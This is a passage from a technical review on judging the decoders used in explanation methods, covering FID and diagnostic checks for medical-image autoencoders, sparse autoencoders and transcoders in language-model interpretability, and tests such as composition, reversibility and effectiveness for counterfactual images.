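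Reconstruction FID compares the means and covariances of 2,048 Inception features between the set of original scans and the set of reconstructions. It doesn't compare each scan with its own reconstruction. If a decoder reproduced every scan perfectly but matched each one to the wrong patient, the two sets would be identical and the FID would be zero.

It also gives little weight to rare features. For a single feature, the FID reduces to (μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)², where μ is the feature's mean, σ is its standard deviation, and the hats mark the values for the reconstructions. Suppose a lesion appears in a share p of the scans and raises one feature from 0 to 1, and the decoder removes it every time. The mean falls from p to 0 and the variance from p(1 − p) to 0, so the contribution to the FID is

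p² + p(1 − p) = p

If a lesion appears in 1% of scans, erasing it from all of them adds only 0.01 to the FID. A slight change in texture that shifts all 2,048 features by 0.03 adds 1.84 (2,048 × 0.03²), more than the difference between the best and worst natural-image autoencoders on RadImageNet. A decoder that erases the lesion could therefore have a lower FID than one that preserves it but slightly changes the texture.

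Inception's features are also a problem because the network was trained to classify photographs, which did not require it to detect small lesions. It may respond strongly to a change in grain that no radiologist would care about. Yellapragada, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders*, therefore judged reconstructions of tissue slides with networks trained on pathology images.

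FID carries some clinical information. Georgiou and colleagues generated two sets of 100,000 synthetic scans and trained a classifier for 19 conditions on each. The classifier trained on the set with the lower FID (40.8 against 72.7) had the higher F1 score (a measure of accuracy across the conditions), at 0.47 against 0.43. But a 32-point difference in FID went with a gain of only 0.04 in F1, so we can infer little about diagnosis from a difference of two or three points between autoencoders.

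Ning and colleagues acknowledge that average scores may miss errors in small lesions. They inspected three magnified reconstructions, of a polyp, a skin lesion and a fracture, and judged that FLUX had kept the important details. These examples show that an autoencoder trained on photographs can preserve such features, but three images are too few to estimate how often it fails.

### Diagnosing from the reconstructions

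A more direct approach is to have a radiologist or a diagnostic classifier examine the reconstructions. In *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains*, Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) passed chest X-rays from two hospital datasets through the unmodified Stable Diffusion autoencoder. The average SSIM was 0.93 for one dataset and 0.85 for the other, a gap they suggest may be due to differences in preprocessing.

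A radiologist compared 100 of the originals with their reconstructions and gave an average score of 4.5 out of 5, where 5 means the reconstruction is essentially as good for diagnosis as the original. The lowest score given was 3, which means errors that might affect a diagnosis.

The reconstructions mostly preserved rib outlines and medical devices, but they scrambled the small text in the corner of the X-rays in almost every case. This hardly matters for a diagnosis, but it could matter a great deal for an audit, because text like this can reveal which hospital took the X-ray. A radiologist could approve a reconstruction even though it has lost the shortcut that the classifier uses.

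Yellapragada and colleagues compared three autoencoders that were trained on natural images and compress images by very different amounts. They classified patches of colorectal tissue into nine types, first from the original patches and then from the reconstructions. They also fine-tuned each decoder on 24 million tissue patches while leaving the encoder unchanged.

| Autoencoder | Pixel values per number in the code | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
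|---|---|---|---|
| None (original patches) | – | 96.31% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12 | 95.99% | 96.41% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 48 | 94.36% | 95.73% |
| DC-AE | 96 | 89.23% | 94.65% |

The change of domain barely raised the error rate with Stable Diffusion 3, but nearly tripled it with DC-AE, from 3.7% to 10.8%. Compression is the obvious explanation, though it may not account for the whole pattern, because the three models also differ in design and training.

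Fine-tuning the decoder recovered about three-quarters of DC-AE's loss. A reconstruction depends only on the code, so the code must already have contained the information needed to recognise the tissue. The original decoder had failed to turn that information into a usable picture. In Kůr and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most of the information missing from the reconstructions was already missing from the code.

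Anyone choosing a decoder by SSIM would have missed this improvement. On a separate set of tissue patches, DC-AE's SSIM was 0.536 before fine-tuning and 0.538 after. Its similarity as measured by UNI, a pathology network, rose from 0.73 to 0.91, although the fine-tuning had directly rewarded agreement with UNI.

These accuracies may overstate how well the reconstructions would work for explanations. Yellapragada and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation for each type of image, which suggests that they trained a new classifier on the reconstructions. Such a classifier can adapt to the decoder's consistent distortions, but an explanation concerns an existing classifier. Average accuracy can also hide changes for individual patients, as it did in Bertrand and Cardei's tests with frozen mammography classifiers.

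Training a decoder on the right domain does not guarantee faithful reconstructions either. Cohen and colleagues used an autoencoder trained on chest X-rays, but reconstructing the images still lowered the predictions for sick patients.

### Small features suffer first

Whether an autoencoder is good enough depends on the task. Using DC-AE's reconstructions instead of the original images lowered scores for recognising tissue types by seven percentage points, but made almost no difference when Yellapragada and colleagues used them to outline glands in colon tissue. The overlap with the experts' outlines was 87.3% for the reconstructions and 87.2% for the originals. Glands are large, whereas the contents of individual cells, which DC-AE visibly altered, cover only a few pixels.

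Size here means size in pixels at the resolution the autoencoder receives. DC-AE shrinks images 32-fold in each direction, so each position in its code uses 32 numbers to represent a 32-by-32-pixel block. Those numbers must encode a feature of five pixels along with everything else in the block. Enlarging the image first devotes more of the code to the feature, but it requires more computation and cannot restore detail that the scan never recorded.

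Greyscale scans may also be easier than photographs for these autoencoders. The original Stable Diffusion autoencoder uses one number for every 48 values in a colour image. An X-ray copied into all three colour channels has only a third as many independent values, so the effective ratio is one to 16. This may partly explain why autoencoders trained on natural images transfer to radiology as well as they do.

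### When the generative prior also comes from photographs

In a latent diffusion model, the denoiser learns which latent codes make up a plausible whole image, and this knowledge is the model's generative prior. The denoiser is more closely tied to its training domain than the autoencoder is.

Adding noise to a scan and then removing it can move unusual values towards the average of the denoiser's training data, even before the classifier guides the result. Suppose a feature follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data, and a patient's scan has the value 4. After noise with standard deviation s is added, the denoiser's best estimate of the original value is the noisy value divided by 1 + s². On average, it therefore returns 2 when s is 1 and 0.8 when s is 2, so stronger noise moves the value closer to the training average.

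Chambon and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's autoencoder worked on X-rays without fine-tuning, but they had to fine-tune the denoiser to generate high-quality X-rays with a chosen disease. They used only ten hand-picked images, five without any findings and five with fluid around the lungs. A classifier recognised the disease in the generated images with 95% accuracy, which is impressive for so little data. But a denoiser fine-tuned on five examples of a disease may make it look much as it did in those five, regardless of which features the explained model responds to.

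Pretraining on photographs can still help a denoiser generate medical scans. Georgiou and colleagues trained denoisers on medical scans, starting from either random weights or weights learned on photographs. With VA-VAE's codes, starting from the photograph weights improved the FID of generated scans from 19.1 to 16.4. For brain MRI, a model that works directly on pixels also did better when pretrained on photographs than on other medical scans, with an FID of 31.7 against 36.7.

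In one denoiser trained on both photographs and medical scans, the early and middle layers had similar activations for the two kinds of image (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7), but in later layers the similarity fell to between 0.35 and 0.5. The processing of edges and textures seems to transfer between domains, while later processing is more specific to each. All these denoisers were eventually trained on medical scans, so the results do not support using one trained only on photographs.

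Even a denoiser with medical training can change things it should leave alone. Ning and colleagues' model, which combines FLUX's unchanged autoencoder with a generator trained on medical images, can produce counterfactual X-rays from text instructions. In some of them, it removed the disease correctly but slightly blurred or moved a catheter or the outline of the heart. If such images were used to explain a classifier, a reader could mistake the altered heart for part of the reason for the classifier's decision.

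Leaving out the denoiser avoids its pull towards photographs, but also removes information about what a whole X-ray looks like. Latent shift with a photographic autoencoder would change the code in whatever direction the classifier's gradient pointed. An autoencoder that copies photographs, X-rays and tissue slides about equally well has probably learned little that is specific to X-rays, such as how the two sides of an enlarged heart move together. The result would likely be scattered local changes, like those Cohen and colleagues saw with large codes.

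The evidence therefore favours reusing the autoencoder over reusing the denoiser. A mildly compressing autoencoder trained on photographs is a reasonable choice for a new type of scan if the feature covers many pixels. For small features, the explainer needs to run the explained model on reconstructions that contain them. The denoiser should be trained on the target domain. In Zeid and Bender's experiments, PathLDM started from weights learned on photographs and was then trained on tissue slides.

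## Decoders for a language model's internal activations

Researchers also use decoders to explain language models, but these decoders usually rebuild the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word). In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the list has 768 numbers. A single number rarely has one clear meaning, so researchers try to describe the whole list as a sum of a few meaningful parts.

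### Features and dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder does this with an encoder and a linear decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a code z that is much longer than h but consists almost entirely of zeros. Each number in z is the strength of one feature. The decoder then computes

ĥ = Wz + b

where b is a fixed offset. Each column of W is the direction that one feature adds to the activation, and the columns together form the dictionary. If a feature for legal terms has strength 2 and a feature for French has strength 0.5, the reconstruction is twice the first column plus half the second, plus b.

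A transcoder has the same form, but it reads the input of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and rebuilds the MLP's output. Each layer of a typical language model contains an MLP, which processes each token separately, and an attention block, which moves information between tokens. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders to trace circuits, the chains of features through which a model reaches an output.

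Like a VAE, a sparse autoencoder has a learned latent space, and its reconstructions can lose information that the explained model uses. However, it has no model of realistic inputs. A face generator may fill a gap with a typical detail, but a sparse autoencoder only adds up columns of its decoder matrix W, and the sum need not be an activation that any text would produce. For GPT-2 Small, W can have 24,576 columns for activations of 768 numbers, so what an explanation loses depends less on the directions in the decoder's Jacobian (which is W) than on how few features can be active at once.

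### The error term

The error term e = h − ĥ is the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct. Running the rest of the model on ĥ instead of h can change the model's output, which is another form of the prediction gap. Adding e back removes the gap. In the two-feature example, now with f(h) = h₁ + 3h₂, a dictionary whose only column is (1, 0) splits the activation (1, 1) into a reconstruction of (1, 0) and an error of (0, 1). The output is correct, but three-quarters of it comes from the error, which the dictionary does not explain.

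*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) keeps the errors as separate nodes in a graph. The group, at Anthropic, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature at one layer can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the graph connects the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate next tokens, and each edge gives one node's direct contribution to another. An error node contributes to later nodes but has no incoming edges, so the computation can't be traced back past it.

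The graph reproduces the model's output exactly when the errors and attention patterns are held fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input. In the example, if the activation changed to (1, 0) but the stored error stayed at (0, 1), the graph would give 4 where the model gives 1. The error term guarantees exact agreement on the original prompt, so this agreement isn't evidence that the features explain the output.

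### How much behaviour depends on the error

In a harder test, which leaves the reconstruction errors out, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a transcoder of 10 million features. The average normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half the test prompts. An error in one layer changes the inputs to later layers, which add errors of their own. The predictions were also fairly easy to change, because the researchers chose prompts where the model was right but less than 80% confident. For the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7% even with 30 million features.

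Two less strict scores keep the error nodes in the graph. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that strongly affect the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. If each step in a five-step chain gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error, the completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

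Newer transcoders still leave a large error. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B, and it left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. A version with the same number of active features in every layer left more than 40% unexplained in layers 15 to 19. Letting the layers share one budget of features lowered this by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, although Zhuo and colleagues report that it also improved the completeness and replacement scores.

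The errors appear to contain information about the particular prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes experiments by Marks and colleagues in which removing errors from the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, severely disrupted the model. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post with preliminary results, found the same for Gemma-2 2B on a test of choosing the right verb form. Copying the error from a sentence with a different subject also moved the model towards the other verb form, which suggests that the error carried some of the grammar. The removal results are weaker evidence, because removal could do damage simply by giving later layers activations unlike any in training.

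Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases they cannot trace the important circuits because error nodes are too common.

### Lower error does not guarantee better features

The size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to its effect on the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and added a trained linear correction. This left more variance unexplained than a transcoder did, but it changed the model's predicted probabilities less. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. When *ReSAE* (2026) replaced several layers of Pythia-1.4B at once, its autoencoders also explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better.

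*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when activations lie along a single line, even zero reconstruction error does not determine the features. If every activation points along (1, 0), the decoder columns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 1, add up to exactly (1.2, 0), but so do infinitely many other pairs. Researchers often measure a feature's importance by removing it. Removing the second feature here leaves (0.6, 0.8), so the experiment would measure the model's response to a direction in which its activations never point.

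*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) made artificial activations from known features. When the autoencoder was limited to fewer active features than the data contained, it mixed features together and reached a lower reconstruction error than the true dictionary, so selecting the dictionary with the lowest error would have ruled out the correct one.

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1 that write directly to later layers. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits the way Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the longer one. If the model uses that reinforcement, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism, even if the transcoder's error is small.

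### When activations point in new directions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were errors, so the graph could not show where the model's refusal came from. They suggest the prompt was too unlike typical text for the transcoder, which would make this a case of domain mismatch.

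Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric account of such failures. They summarise the activations h on a set of texts by the matrix M = E[hhᵀ]. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λ is the average squared size of the activations along its eigenvector. The r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the active subspace. The dictionary W has a corresponding subspace spanned by its r leading singular vectors, which are the directions in which its columns are largest overall.

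Let Π be the projection onto a subspace. The distance between the new active subspace and the dictionary's subspace is

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dec‖

where the norm is the square root of the summed squared entries. It is 0 when the subspaces coincide and √(2r) when they are perpendicular. Lim and colleagues call this distance the "faithfulness gap", although its definition does not involve the model's output.

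Their first proposition limits how far the active subspace can move when the data change:

‖Π_new − Π_old‖ ≤ (2/γ_old) · ‖M_new − M_old‖

where γ = λ_r − λ_{r+1} is the drop in size between the last direction inside the subspace and the first one outside it.

The second proposition concerns projection loss, L(Π) = E‖h − Πh‖² on the new data. Some loss is unavoidable with only r directions, and the new active subspace gives the smallest possible loss. The rest is avoidable, and the distance bounds it from both sides:

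(γ_new/2) · Δ² ≤ L(Π_dec) − L(Π_new) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) · Δ²

where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_new.

Suppose two-dimensional activations originally have an average squared size of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the dictionary's subspace is the horizontal line. New text rotates this pattern by 30°. The distance is √2 · sin 30°, or 0.71, within the first proposition's limit of 1.41. The horizontal line now loses 10 sin² 30° + cos² 30° = 3.25, while the best line would lose 1, so the avoidable loss is 2.25. In two dimensions, both of the second proposition's bounds equal this value. A 90° rotation would raise the avoidable loss to 9.

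A large distance can also be harmless. If the sizes along two directions were 1.01 and 1.00 and then swapped, the active subspace would turn by 90°, the maximum, but the avoidable loss would be only 0.01.

### Tests on a toy network and two language models

Lim and colleagues first tested the account on a small network with 256 hidden activations. They gradually rotated and stretched the distribution of its inputs while keeping the total variance constant. As the shift grew, the active subspace moved farther from an unchanged sparse autoencoder, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error rose. The size of the shift correlated with the movement of the active subspace at 0.993.

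They then trained dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small and one layer of Pythia-1.4B. The new texts were web pages collected later than the models' training data, financial filings, and prompts that provoke hallucinations. The table shows the distance between each dictionary and the active subspace with r = 64, where the maximum possible distance is 11.31.

| Dictionary | Original data | Newer web pages | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
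|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Pythia transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| GPT-2 sparse autoencoder | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Pythia sparse autoencoder | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The transcoders behave roughly as the theory predicts. The sparse autoencoders were already far from the active subspace on their own training data, so we can learn little about them from a bound on how far that subspace moves. One reason may be that the singular vectors of W weight every column equally, however often its feature is active. A dictionary can also use directions beyond its 64 leading ones, so its real reconstruction error can be much smaller than the projection loss.

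Neither proposition concerns causal faithfulness, the effect that the features have on the model's output. Lim and colleagues measure this separately, mainly with normalised comprehensiveness:

nComp = (ℓ₀ − ℓ₃₂) / |ℓ₀ − ℓ_∅|

Here ℓ₀ is the model's score for the target token when it runs on the full reconstruction, ℓ₃₂ is the score after removing the top 32 features, and ℓ_∅ is the score after removing all features. A higher value of the measure is supposed to be better. The formula does not include the original activation, so the measure leaves out whatever the error term contributed.

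The unchanged transcoders had these scores:

| Model | Held-out original data | Newer web pages | Financial filings | Hallucination prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| Pythia | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |

The distance grew in all six shifted settings, but the score fell in only one. Scores from different kinds of text may not be comparable, so the shift could still have harmed the explanations. These results don't show that a larger distance makes explanations less faithful.

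### Rotating the dictionary and refitting it

Lim and colleagues' repair, the geometry-adaptive explainer, changes only the decoder. It needs about 2,000 activations from the new texts and no labels.

The first step rotates the dictionary's subspace onto the new active subspace, using the rotation that changes the columns least. In the two-dimensional example, the column (1, 0) becomes (0.87, 0.5). Any part of a column outside the r leading directions disappears.

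The second step refits the columns so that the existing feature strengths z reproduce the new activations as well as possible. It minimises

average ‖h − Wz − b‖² + λ_geom‖(I − Π_new)W‖² + λ_pres‖W − W_rot‖²

The second term penalises columns that leave the new active subspace, and the third keeps them close to the rotated dictionary, W_rot. This problem has an exact solution, so the repair takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia, not counting the search for good settings.

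The next table shows what each step contributed for the GPT-2 transcoder on the hallucination prompts. The last column is the change in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Decoder | Subspace distance | nComp | Change in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 | – |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
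| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

Rotation alone removed the distance but made the causal score much worse, probably because it kept only 32 of 768 directions. When Lim and colleagues used only the rotation on GPT-2's sparse autoencoders and kept 512 directions, nComp improved on all three kinds of text. The refit alone produced most of the improvement in prediction loss but left most of the distance.

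The repair had the highest nComp in 11 of 12 comparisons across both models, both kinds of dictionary and all three shifts, ahead of methods that trained on up to 100 million tokens. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, it raised nComp only from 0.789 to 0.794, but it took about 30 seconds, while fine-tuning took more than five hours.

These gains should be interpreted with some caution. Lim and colleagues chose the repair's settings partly by nComp on separate examples of the same kind of text, which favours the repair on that measure. The repair also raised GPT-2's transcoder score from 1.011 to 1.109 on held-out original data, so not all of the benefit comes from correcting a shift. A higher score also isn't always better. Pythia's transcoder reached 1.652 on financial filings, meaning that removing 32 features lowered the target's score by 65% more than removing every feature would. This can happen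 when the remaining features strongly lower the target's score.

### What happens to a feature's meaning

Refitting the decoder on new texts leaves the encoder unchanged, so each feature is still active on the same words with the same strength. But refitting changes the feature's decoder column, and therefore its effect on the model's output. Suppose a feature has the column (1, 0), and in the new texts a second property always appears with it, so the activations are (z, 0.5z). Refitting changes the column to (1, 0.5), which makes the reconstruction perfect. If the output is h₁ + 3h₂, removing one unit of the feature now lowers the output by 2.5 instead of 1. The feature looks more important because the decoder has added the second property to it, much as a face generator adds make-up along with a smile.

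Lim and colleagues give an example in which repairing the dictionary reversed the sign of an effect. For a prompt that GPT-2 completes with "American", they took three features and compared their direct effect on nationality words with their effect on unrelated words. The difference was −0.55 with the original dictionary and +1.39 after the repair. They present this as an improvement, but they had selected the features based on their post-repair effect. A researcher who had labelled these features using the original columns would need to recheck the labels.

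A fairer test used only the original dictionary to select features for nationalities, first names and professions. On new prompts, the direct effects kept their sign in 93% to 96% of cases, and their correlation with the original effects was 0.86 to 0.93. Most features therefore kept roughly the same role, but the effects of a few changed sign, and an explanation of a single prompt may depend on one of those features.

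The repair also can't create a feature that the encoder lacks, because a new decoder can only reuse the feature strengths that the old encoder produces. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for Gemma-2 9B. On clinical text, the general-purpose autoencoders left more error that a linear function of the activation could predict, which suggests that they had missed some medical features. Training on the new domain can add such features. A new decoder would help with the scrambled malware request only if the old encoder's feature strengths still distinguished the scrambled words from one another.

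## Checks on decoder quality and what each one misses

A user can run the first few checks on a decoder before generating any explanations. Starting with the ones that take the least effort makes sense, because a decoder that fails them is rarely worth testing further.

### Reconstructing held-out images

The first check is to encode and decode images that the decoder did not see in training, taken from the hospital, camera or laboratory whose images need explaining. The user should report the error separately for each class and for each region that might matter. For a region R with |R| pixels, the error is

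error(R) = (1/|R|) Σ_{i∈R} (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

An average error over a whole image can hide large errors in a small region. If a lesion covers 20 by 20 pixels of a 512-by-512 scan, and the squared error is 100 times as large inside the lesion as elsewhere, the lesion raises the average error by only about 15%, because it takes up just 0.15% of the scan. That increase could easily be mistaken for an ordinary difference between two decoders. An average over a dataset can hide large errors on rare classes in the same way.

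This check finds blurred or missing features, but only in regions that someone has marked. It doesn't use the model being explained or test any edits, so even the trivial decoder D(z) = z passes perfectly.

### Running the frozen model on both versions

The next step is to run the explained model, without retraining it, on each original and its reconstruction. The results to record are the prediction gap for each image, the share of decisions that change, and the similarity of the attribution maps. Averages are not enough, because the autoencoders in Bertrand and Cardei's mammography tests scored well on SSIM and AUC, but their reconstructions still flipped many individual predictions.

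The number of test images limits what a clean result can show. If no decision changes among n images, the true rate of changes could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 100 scans, that limit is 3%. With only ten scans of a rare disease, the 3/n approximation is less accurate, and the exact limit is about 26%.

The user can interpret the map similarity by comparing it with two reference points. The lower one is the map similarity for unrelated images of the same class, and the upper one is the map similarity for an image and a copy shifted by one pixel.

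A decoder that cannot draw a hospital marker can still pass this check if none of the test images contains one. The check also examines only x̂, so it cannot detect problems that begin once the code changes. Two tests described earlier are useful at this stage. A reference autoencoder helps separate the decoder's losses from the classifier's, and a classifier with random weights reveals changes that occur whatever the classifier computes.

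### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

Testing edits is harder because nobody can observe the correct counterfactual for a real image. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) instead tests properties that correct counterfactuals must have. The tests apply to models that take an image x, its attributes a and new attributes a*, and return an edited image C(x, a, a*).

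Composition means that setting the attributes to the values they already have should change nothing:

composition(m) = d(x, Cᵐ(x, a, a))

Here d is a distance between images and m is the number of times the model is applied. When m = 1, this is ordinary reconstruction error. With larger m, small errors build up until they are easy to see.

Reversibility means that changing an attribute and then changing it back should return the original:

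reversibility(m) = d(x, Pᵐ(x)), where P(x) = C(C(x, a, a*), a*, a)

Effectiveness means that the edited image should have the requested attributes. A separate classifier or regression model Â_k, called a pseudo-oracle, estimates attribute k from the image:

effectiveness_k = d_k(Â_k(C(x, a, a*)), a*_k)

Monteiro and colleagues tried the three tests on coloured handwritten digits. The table shows some of the results, with hue errors in percentage points of the colour scale.

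| Model | Composition error, one pass | Correct digit after changing the digit | Hue error after changing the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input unchanged | 0 | 10.5% | 1.4 |
| VAE that ignores the input and decodes a random code | 19.0 | 97.1% | 1.3 |
| VAE | 6.0 | 98.7% | 1.3 |
| GAN | 4.9 | 94.3% | 1.6 |
| VAE trained on digits whose hue depends on the digit | 9.2 | 97.1% | 10.7 |

The first two rows show why no single test is enough. A model that returns its input has perfect composition and reversibility but never makes the edit, while one that ignores its input makes the edit but draws a different image. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the three scores can rank two models only if one is better on all three.

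After ten passes through the ordinary VAE, little of the original image was left, and the composition error had risen from 6.0 to 17.4, close to the 19.0 for a random code.

The last row of the table quantifies the smile-and-make-up problem. When hue followed the digit in the training data, changing the digit also changed the hue. Measuring the attributes that should have stayed the same reveals these extra changes. Resampling the training data to make digit and hue independent reduced the error only to 6.4, because some digit-hue combinations were missing. When 1% of the training digits had random hues, resampling reduced the error to 2.3.

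The pseudo-oracle can also learn a shortcut. A pseudo-oracle trained on digits with correlated hues, including the 1% of exceptions, recognised 90.7% of test digits, compared with 99.2% for one trained on unbiased data. Monteiro and colleagues found that this barely changed the ranking of the models, but it made the scores less trustworthy.

An experiment on faces measured the conflict between accurate reconstruction and editing. When all 42 of a model's latent variables came from the original photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and the F1 score for changing a smile was 0.85. Taking only eight from the photograph raised the F1 score to 0.93 but also raised the composition error to 20.9.

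### What a larger comparison found

Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, compared a VAE, a GAN and a hierarchical VAE, whose code has many layers, on digits, small photographs of faces and brain MRI scans. They left out reversibility because some edits cannot be undone. If a model removes a person's glasses, for instance, the edited photograph may not show which glasses to put back. These are their composition results for faces (in the simpler of two set-ups) and brains:

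| Images and model | LPIPS, 1 pass | LPIPS, 10 passes | Pixel distance, 1 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, VAE | 0.295 | 0.424 | 127.8 |
| Faces, hierarchical VAE | 0.063 | 0.200 | 129.4 |
| Faces, GAN | 0.290 | 0.462 | 115.3 |
| Brains, VAE | 0.306 | 0.384 | 18.9 |
| Brains, hierarchical VAE | 0.101 | 0.156 | 3.4 |
| Brains, GAN | 0.268 | 0.323 | 24.3 |

The hierarchical VAE did best overall, but the choice of distance matters. On faces, pixel distance favoured the GAN, although it altered people's features and the background. On brains, the GAN scored better than the plain VAE on LPIPS, but its sharp images distorted the grey and white matter, and the VAE's blurry ones kept the structure.

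The effectiveness check revealed other failures. When the models had to change the volume of the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces), the error was 0.04 for the hierarchical VAE, 0.20 for the VAE and 0.22 for the GAN. In one example, the ventricles should have shrunk, but the VAE left them unchanged and the GAN enlarged them.

Two features of the set-up may flatter the hierarchical VAE. On faces, it at first ignored the requested attributes, a failure that composition cannot detect. Melistas and colleagues corrected this with extra training that uses attribute classifiers, which could also help on a test scored by attribute classifiers. Both kinds of VAE also reuse the input's pixels:

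x* = μ* + (σ*/σ)(x − μ)

where μ and σ are the decoder's mean and spread for each pixel, and the stars mark their values after the edit. Like a skip connection, this formula can pass on detail that the code lacks.

### Where the three tests break down

The composition check doesn't suit every generator. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits it as ill-defined for guided diffusion models. Guidance exaggerates the requested attributes, so it can change an image even when the image already has them. Other methods pass the check automatically. For example, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use an inversion that reproduces the original exactly because it stores the noise needed at every diffusion step.

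*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter check, which is to make several changes one at a time and compare the result with making them all at once. In another stricter check, Bender, Kunz and colleagues re-encode each decoded counterfactual and count it only if the classifier being explained changed its decision and the edited component moved in the intended direction. This check needs no attribute labels, but it doesn't rule out other components moving too.

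The three original tests check whether a decoder carries out labelled edits, but they do not run the explained model, which may depend on something nobody labelled. Latent shift has no attribute input, so only composition applies to it directly.

### Warnings for a single input

A decoder that works well on average can fail on the image in front of the user. Yang, Xu and Chen (2022), in *Out-of-domain GAN inversion via Invertibility Decomposition for Photo-Realistic Human Face Manipulation*, predict an invertibility mask m, which marks the parts of a face photograph that a GAN cannot rebuild, such as earrings or a complicated background. The final image takes those parts from the original:

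output = m · x + (1 − m) · x̂

Yang and colleagues point out that simply marking pixels with a large reconstruction error produces a noisy mask, because a slightly misplaced jaw or hairline also causes large errors. They therefore train a network to align the generator's internal features with the photograph while it predicts the mask. The remaining errors then concentrate on objects that the generator cannot draw.

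That correction would be risky on a medical scan. If a decoder draws an enlarged heart at normal size, the shift might stretch the outline back into place and leave the error unmarked. The mask's size also depends on a setting. Yang and colleagues aimed for masks covering 25% to 30% of the image, but with looser settings the mask covered nearly everything except the eyes and mouth. The mask therefore indicates where problems are most likely, but its edge is not a measured boundary of the decoder range.

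Another warning comes from reconstructing the image twice. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AEDR*, compute

t = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x̂ − x̂₂‖², where x̂₂ = D(E(x̂))

If the decoder's own model produced x, both passes lose about the same amount and t is close to 1. If x comes from elsewhere, the first pass moves it towards images the decoder can produce, so the second pass loses much less and t is well above 1. Textured images tend to have a higher t, so Wang and colleagues multiply t by a measure of smoothness. They set a threshold from 500 images the model generated.

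The method was meant to identify which generator made an image, and it does that well. With Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder, it distinguished that model's images from those of seven other generators with 98.5% to 99.9% accuracy. With FLUX's autoencoder, accuracy was 87.8% to 99.4%.

An explainer works with patients' scans, which never come from the decoder's own model, so even a scan much like the training data may have a ratio above 1. It is more useful to compare a scan's ratio with those of held-out real scans from the decoder's training domain, which requires a new threshold. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the errors. A decoder that brightens every image by the same amount on each pass has a ratio of exactly 1, however large the change.

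Yang and colleagues evaluated their method on face reconstruction and editing, and Wang and colleagues evaluated theirs on tracing generated images. Neither method's published tests cover explanations, so the results don't show that the warnings identify misleading ones. A first test would check whether the mask or the ratio predicts the prediction gap on held-out images. The gap also works as a warning for a single input and takes little compute.

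### Planting a feature with a known effect

Nobody usually knows which features a classifier relies on, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation has missed one. A planted-feature test creates a case where the answer is known:

1. Add a marker, such as a dot, to most training images of one class and to few of the other.
2. Train a classifier on them, then paste the marker into held-out images and remove it again to confirm that the prediction responds.
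3. Reconstruct images that contain the marker, and check whether the marker and its effect on the prediction survive.
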